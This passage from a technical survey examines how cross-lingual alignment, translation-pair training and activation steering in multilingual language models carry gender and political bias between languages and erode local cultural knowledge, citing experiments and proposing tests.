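Alignment more than doubles the stereotype in B if English still has it, and halves it if engineers have already corrected English.

Political opinions seem to spread similarly. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) reports that training a model to change its political opinions in one language also affects its answers in others. It contrasts this with earlier work in which cultural differences between twelve languages remained after such training, so the effect may depend on the topic.

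### Choosing a target language for word vectors

Before models learned many languages at once, researchers often trained word vectors separately for each language and then mapped them all into one target space, usually the English one. Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether the choice of target changed the measured bias. They used 257 pairs of occupation words, such as Spanish "doctor" and "doctora", and ten pairs of gender words, such as "él" and "ella". Their score is the average over occupations of

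|d(masculine form, male words) − d(feminine form, female words)|

where d is one minus the average cosine. Most English occupations have only one form, which serves as both. The scores were:

| Language | Own space | English space | Spanish space | German space | French space | Debiased English space |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.083 | – | 0.064 | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.050 |
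| Spanish | 0.080 | 0.089 | – | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| German | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.072 | – | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| French | 0.094 | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.078 | – | 0.091 |

Mapping English into the Spanish space lowered the English score by 23%, while mapping Spanish into the English space raised the Spanish score by 11%. Mapping Spanish into a debiased English space lowered the Spanish score by 17%.

A pure rotation would have left these scores unchanged, so the mappings must also have stretched or shrunk some directions. The resulting loss of detail can lower the score by itself. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to targets with grammatical gender, but Turkish, which has none, lowered the English score the most, by 29%. Turkish was also the worst target for translation, with only 53% of English words matched correctly, compared with around 80% for the other targets. Loss of detail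 therefore explains the Turkish result better than grammatical gender does.

The choice of target also affected a classifier that predicted occupations from Spanish biographies. Its average accuracy gap between men and women was 6.6 points with the original Spanish vectors, 7.1 after mapping to English, 5.6 after mapping to debiased English and 4.3 after mapping to French. The results were less consistent for a classifier trained in English and adapted to Spanish. With gender-balanced training data, the gap was 8.0 points in the English space and 4.5 in the Spanish space, but with the original data it was 2.8 in the English space and 3.5 in the Spanish space.

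Current models learn all their languages together, so nobody has to choose a target space. But English often acts much like a target space in later alignment training, where each sentence pair usually includes an English sentence.

### Training on pairs of translations

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, alternated between training a model on a task and training it to match translations. For a sentence s with translation t, the matching loss is

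−log p, with p = exp(cos(h_s, h_t)/τ) / Σ_v exp(cos(h_s, h_v)/τ)

Here h is a sentence's average vector in a middle layer, the sum runs over the candidate sentences v in the batch, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the incorrect candidates most similar to s. The loss falls as the translation becomes more similar to s relative to the other candidates.

In Llama 3 8B, alignment raised the rate of correctly matched translations across 20 languages from 39.4% to 73.2%. When extracting details such as times and places from commands, the model's score in languages without task training rose from 60.2 to 61.7, with a gain of 3.8 points in the five languages used for alignment. A few hundred sentence pairs per language were enough. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the task score rose by 1.8 points although the matching rate did not improve, so better transfer doesn't always require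 measurably closer translations.

Placing the loss at layer 8 of 32 in Llama lowered the transfer score to 58.0. Placing it at the last layer gave 62.0, slightly higher than at the middle layer, but the gains were less even across languages.

Liu and Niehues did not measure bias, and the loss may barely affect stereotype positions. It pulls a pair of translations together with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct translation. If "nurse" has a cosine of 0.92 with its translation and 0.5 with each of 31 other candidates, and the temperature τ is 0.05, then p is 0.993. The pull is then almost zero, even if the remaining difference between the two words is entirely about gender. Engineers would need batches containing sentences that differ only in gender to align the gender component as well.

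The sentence pairs can also introduce a stereotype, because systems that translate "the nurse" into Spanish tend to choose "la enfermera". Suppose the feminine and masculine translations sit at 2 and −2 on the gender axis, and nine in ten are feminine. The English position that minimizes the average squared distance to the translations is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, so alignment would pull a neutral English word towards the female end. Including both translations equally often would make that position 0. No one appears to have tested this with a current model.

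Making vectors more similar across languages doesn't guarantee that knowledge spreads between them. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) added an alignment loss to the pretraining of an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters. With the loss, the measure of shared knowledge ranged from 0.3% to 2.5%, compared with 0.9% without it. If associations behave like facts, neither a stereotype nor its correction would spread much from one language to the other.

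### Shifting and steering vectors at inference

Engineers can also change a model's vectors while it runs, without retraining it. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. They took the difference between the two languages' mean vectors, usually scaled it up, and added it at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this improved average accuracy by 2.8 to 4.9 points on three benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark with the largest gain, adding random vectors of the same length improved accuracy by 1.4 points, so most of the improvement depended on the difference between the languages' vectors.

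A shift like this adds the same vector to "nurse", "doctor" and "woman", so it can't change the distances between them on the gender axis at that layer. It should be a safer way to align languages than training, although later layers could respond differently to the shifted vectors. Its effect on local knowledge is less predictable. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), steering with language vectors improved answers to cultural questions for some language-region combinations and worsened them for others.

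Two methods from 2026 share the abbreviation CLAS. The first, Cross-Lingual Activation Steering, comes from Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models*. It sorts neurons by how many of 12 languages activate them, then rescales them in a few late layers:

- shared neurons: h′ = (1 − ρ)h
- neurons specific to one language: h′ = (1 + α)h

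where ρ is the number of language-specific neurons divided by the number of shared ones. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.6 points on an inference test and 5.3 on a question-answering test, while the gains for Qwen 2.5 7B were mostly smaller. The vectors for other languages generally moved away from the English ones, so the method improved performance without bringing languages closer to English.

These results don't establish that language-specific neurons caused the gains. On the question-answering test and a story-completion test, the best value of α was −1, which switches those neurons off. The question-answering score also penalises extra words, and in Pokharel and colleagues' published German examples, the original model answered correctly and then kept writing, so part of the gain may come from shorter answers. Results also varied by language, and Qwen's Hindi score fell from 33.1 to 26.0.

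Nadeem and colleagues use the second method, Cross-Lingual Alignment Steering, to reduce political leanings. It rotates each language's vectors towards English, then adds a direction that points from biased to neutral answers. The steering is strongest when the model is most confident about the next word, because its strength is γ(1 − u), where γ is the maximum strength and u measures the model's uncertainty from 0 to 1.

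Before steering, the average stance was −2.2 in Persian and 1.2 in Amharic, on a scale from −10 to 10. Steering brought the average close to zero in most languages. But the score is a classifier's confidence in how it classifies an answer, multiplied by a fixed weight, so vaguer answers can look more neutral. Nadeem and colleagues also warn that using English as the reference may leave some English-centred bias in place, especially in culturally distant languages.

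### Losing local knowledge

The right answer to some questions depends on where the user lives. The emergency number, for example, differs between the United States and Spain. Such local knowledge and local stereotypes are both part of r_L, the part of a representation specific to one language, so training that shrinks r_L without regard to its content will weaken both.

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured this cost in Gemma 3 12B, using six languages other than English. They tested general knowledge with translated academic questions and local knowledge with BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life. They removed country names from BLEnD, so the model had to infer the country from the language. The gains in general knowledge were:

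- 2.3 points from aligning middle layers with the same kind of loss that Liu and Niehues used
- 1.9 points from training the model to prefer answers in the language of the question
- 0.9 points from training on translated instructions alone
- 0.3 points from steering towards English at inference

All four methods lowered accuracy on BLEnD. Training on answers in the language of the question lowered it most, by 3.4 points, and translated instructions lowered it least. All three training methods used translations of the same English instructions, so some of the loss could come from the content of those instructions. But the two methods with an extra alignment objective lost more accuracy than translated instructions alone, which suggests that alignment adds to the loss.

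Some of the lost knowledge was still in the model. Han and colleagues computed the difference between vectors for questions with and without the country name and added it at a middle layer. This raised BLEnD accuracy from 46.9% to 48.1% in the model trained on translated instructions. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such a direction computed in English also works in other languages.

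Steering towards English worked best at layer 20 of 48, and steering towards local answers worked best at layer 28. Using both improved general and local knowledge more than steering towards English alone. More strongly aligned models responded less to steering, and Han and colleagues conclude that alignment irrecoverably removes some local knowledge. The evidence doesn't show that the loss is irrecoverable, since a different steering direction or some retraining might recover more.

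*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller downside. The most reliable method trained three models to rank possible answers in the same order in every language, using questions whose answers don't depend on culture. After this training, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on questions whose correct answers differ between languages rose by 0.5 points in Chinese and 1.7 in Persian. When the three models had to write their own answers to BLEnD questions, the change in accuracy in languages other than English ranged from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 4.3.

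The training may have done little harm because it had little effect on cultural questions. It raised consistency between languages by 6 to 16 points on the kind of question used in training, but by at most 4 points on a set of regional questions. A correction for bias taught this way might also have little effect on questions unlike its training examples.

Languages with little data seem to be at greater risk. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) trained a model on cultural answers that agreed across languages, which improved English answers about 16 regions by 5.0 points on average. Performance fell in Hausa, Assamese and Sundanese, which the paper attributes to their small share (under 1%) of the cultural training data. More generally, *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) found that explicit cultural content declines sharply in the data used after pretraining, when much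 alignment training takes place.

### Recommendations from each explanation

The four explanations recommend different changes, and researchers have tested only parts of them:

| Explanation | What to align | What to leave language-specific | Data to change | What to measure before and after | What researchers have tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared concepts | Middle layers | Last layers, which choose words | Correct text in one well-represented language | Occupations' positions in every language | Middle-layer alignment, for task performance |
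| Parameter reuse | Middle layers, after correcting English | Later layers that support local answers | Add local text where there is little | Movement towards English positions; local knowledge | Mapping to debiased English, for word vectors; local steering in later layers |
| Similar text | Axes, using a rotation | Stereotype positions | Correct each language's text separately | Positions compared with local surveys | Rotation before political steering; pronoun editing in English |
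| Grammar, names or measurement | Only an axis estimated without grammar or names | Features for grammatical agreement | Include both genders in translations of neutral sentences | Axis cosines compared with shuffled labels; agreement errors | Removing grammatical gender in Spanish and French, without alignment |

If the overlap comes from shared concepts, alignment adds little where translations are already close, so engineers should concentrate on languages that the model represents poorly. If it comes from parameter reuse, aligning languages before correcting the bias could spread the English stereotype to languages with little text. If it comes from similar text, a rotation lets engineers use the same axis in several languages, but it doesn't change where each language places "nurse" on that axis, so they still have to correct each position separately. If it comes from grammar, aligning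 a Spanish gender axis with an English one could carry the grammatical gender of words like "table" and "bridge" into English.

"Middle layers" is only a rough guide. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) offers a more exact rule for choosing a layer, based on the correlations between vectors for different languages. For each layer, it divides the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix by the sum of all its eigenvalues to get a fraction, f. It then picks a layer where f is close to 0.5, so that shared and language-specific information are in balance. If all pairs among 21 languages had the same correlation c, f would be (1 + 20c)/21, and the chosen layer would be one where c is close to 0.475. The paper tested the rule for controlling which language a model writes in, not for bias.

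Correcting bias at one layer may not work for every attribute. Gamboa and colleagues found that neurons for disability bias in Llama-3.1-8B were more concentrated in early layers than those for other biases, so a correction in the middle layers could come too late for some of the disability-bias neurons.

Alignment needs so few sentence pairs that a laboratory could easily test whether the order of correction and alignment matters. It would correct the bias in English before alignment in one copy of a model and after alignment in another, then compare the positions of several hundred occupations in each language. A third copy, aligned using both masculine and feminine translations of each neutral sentence, would show whether the sentence pairs add a stereotype. Testing all three on BLEnD would show how much local knowledge each had lost.
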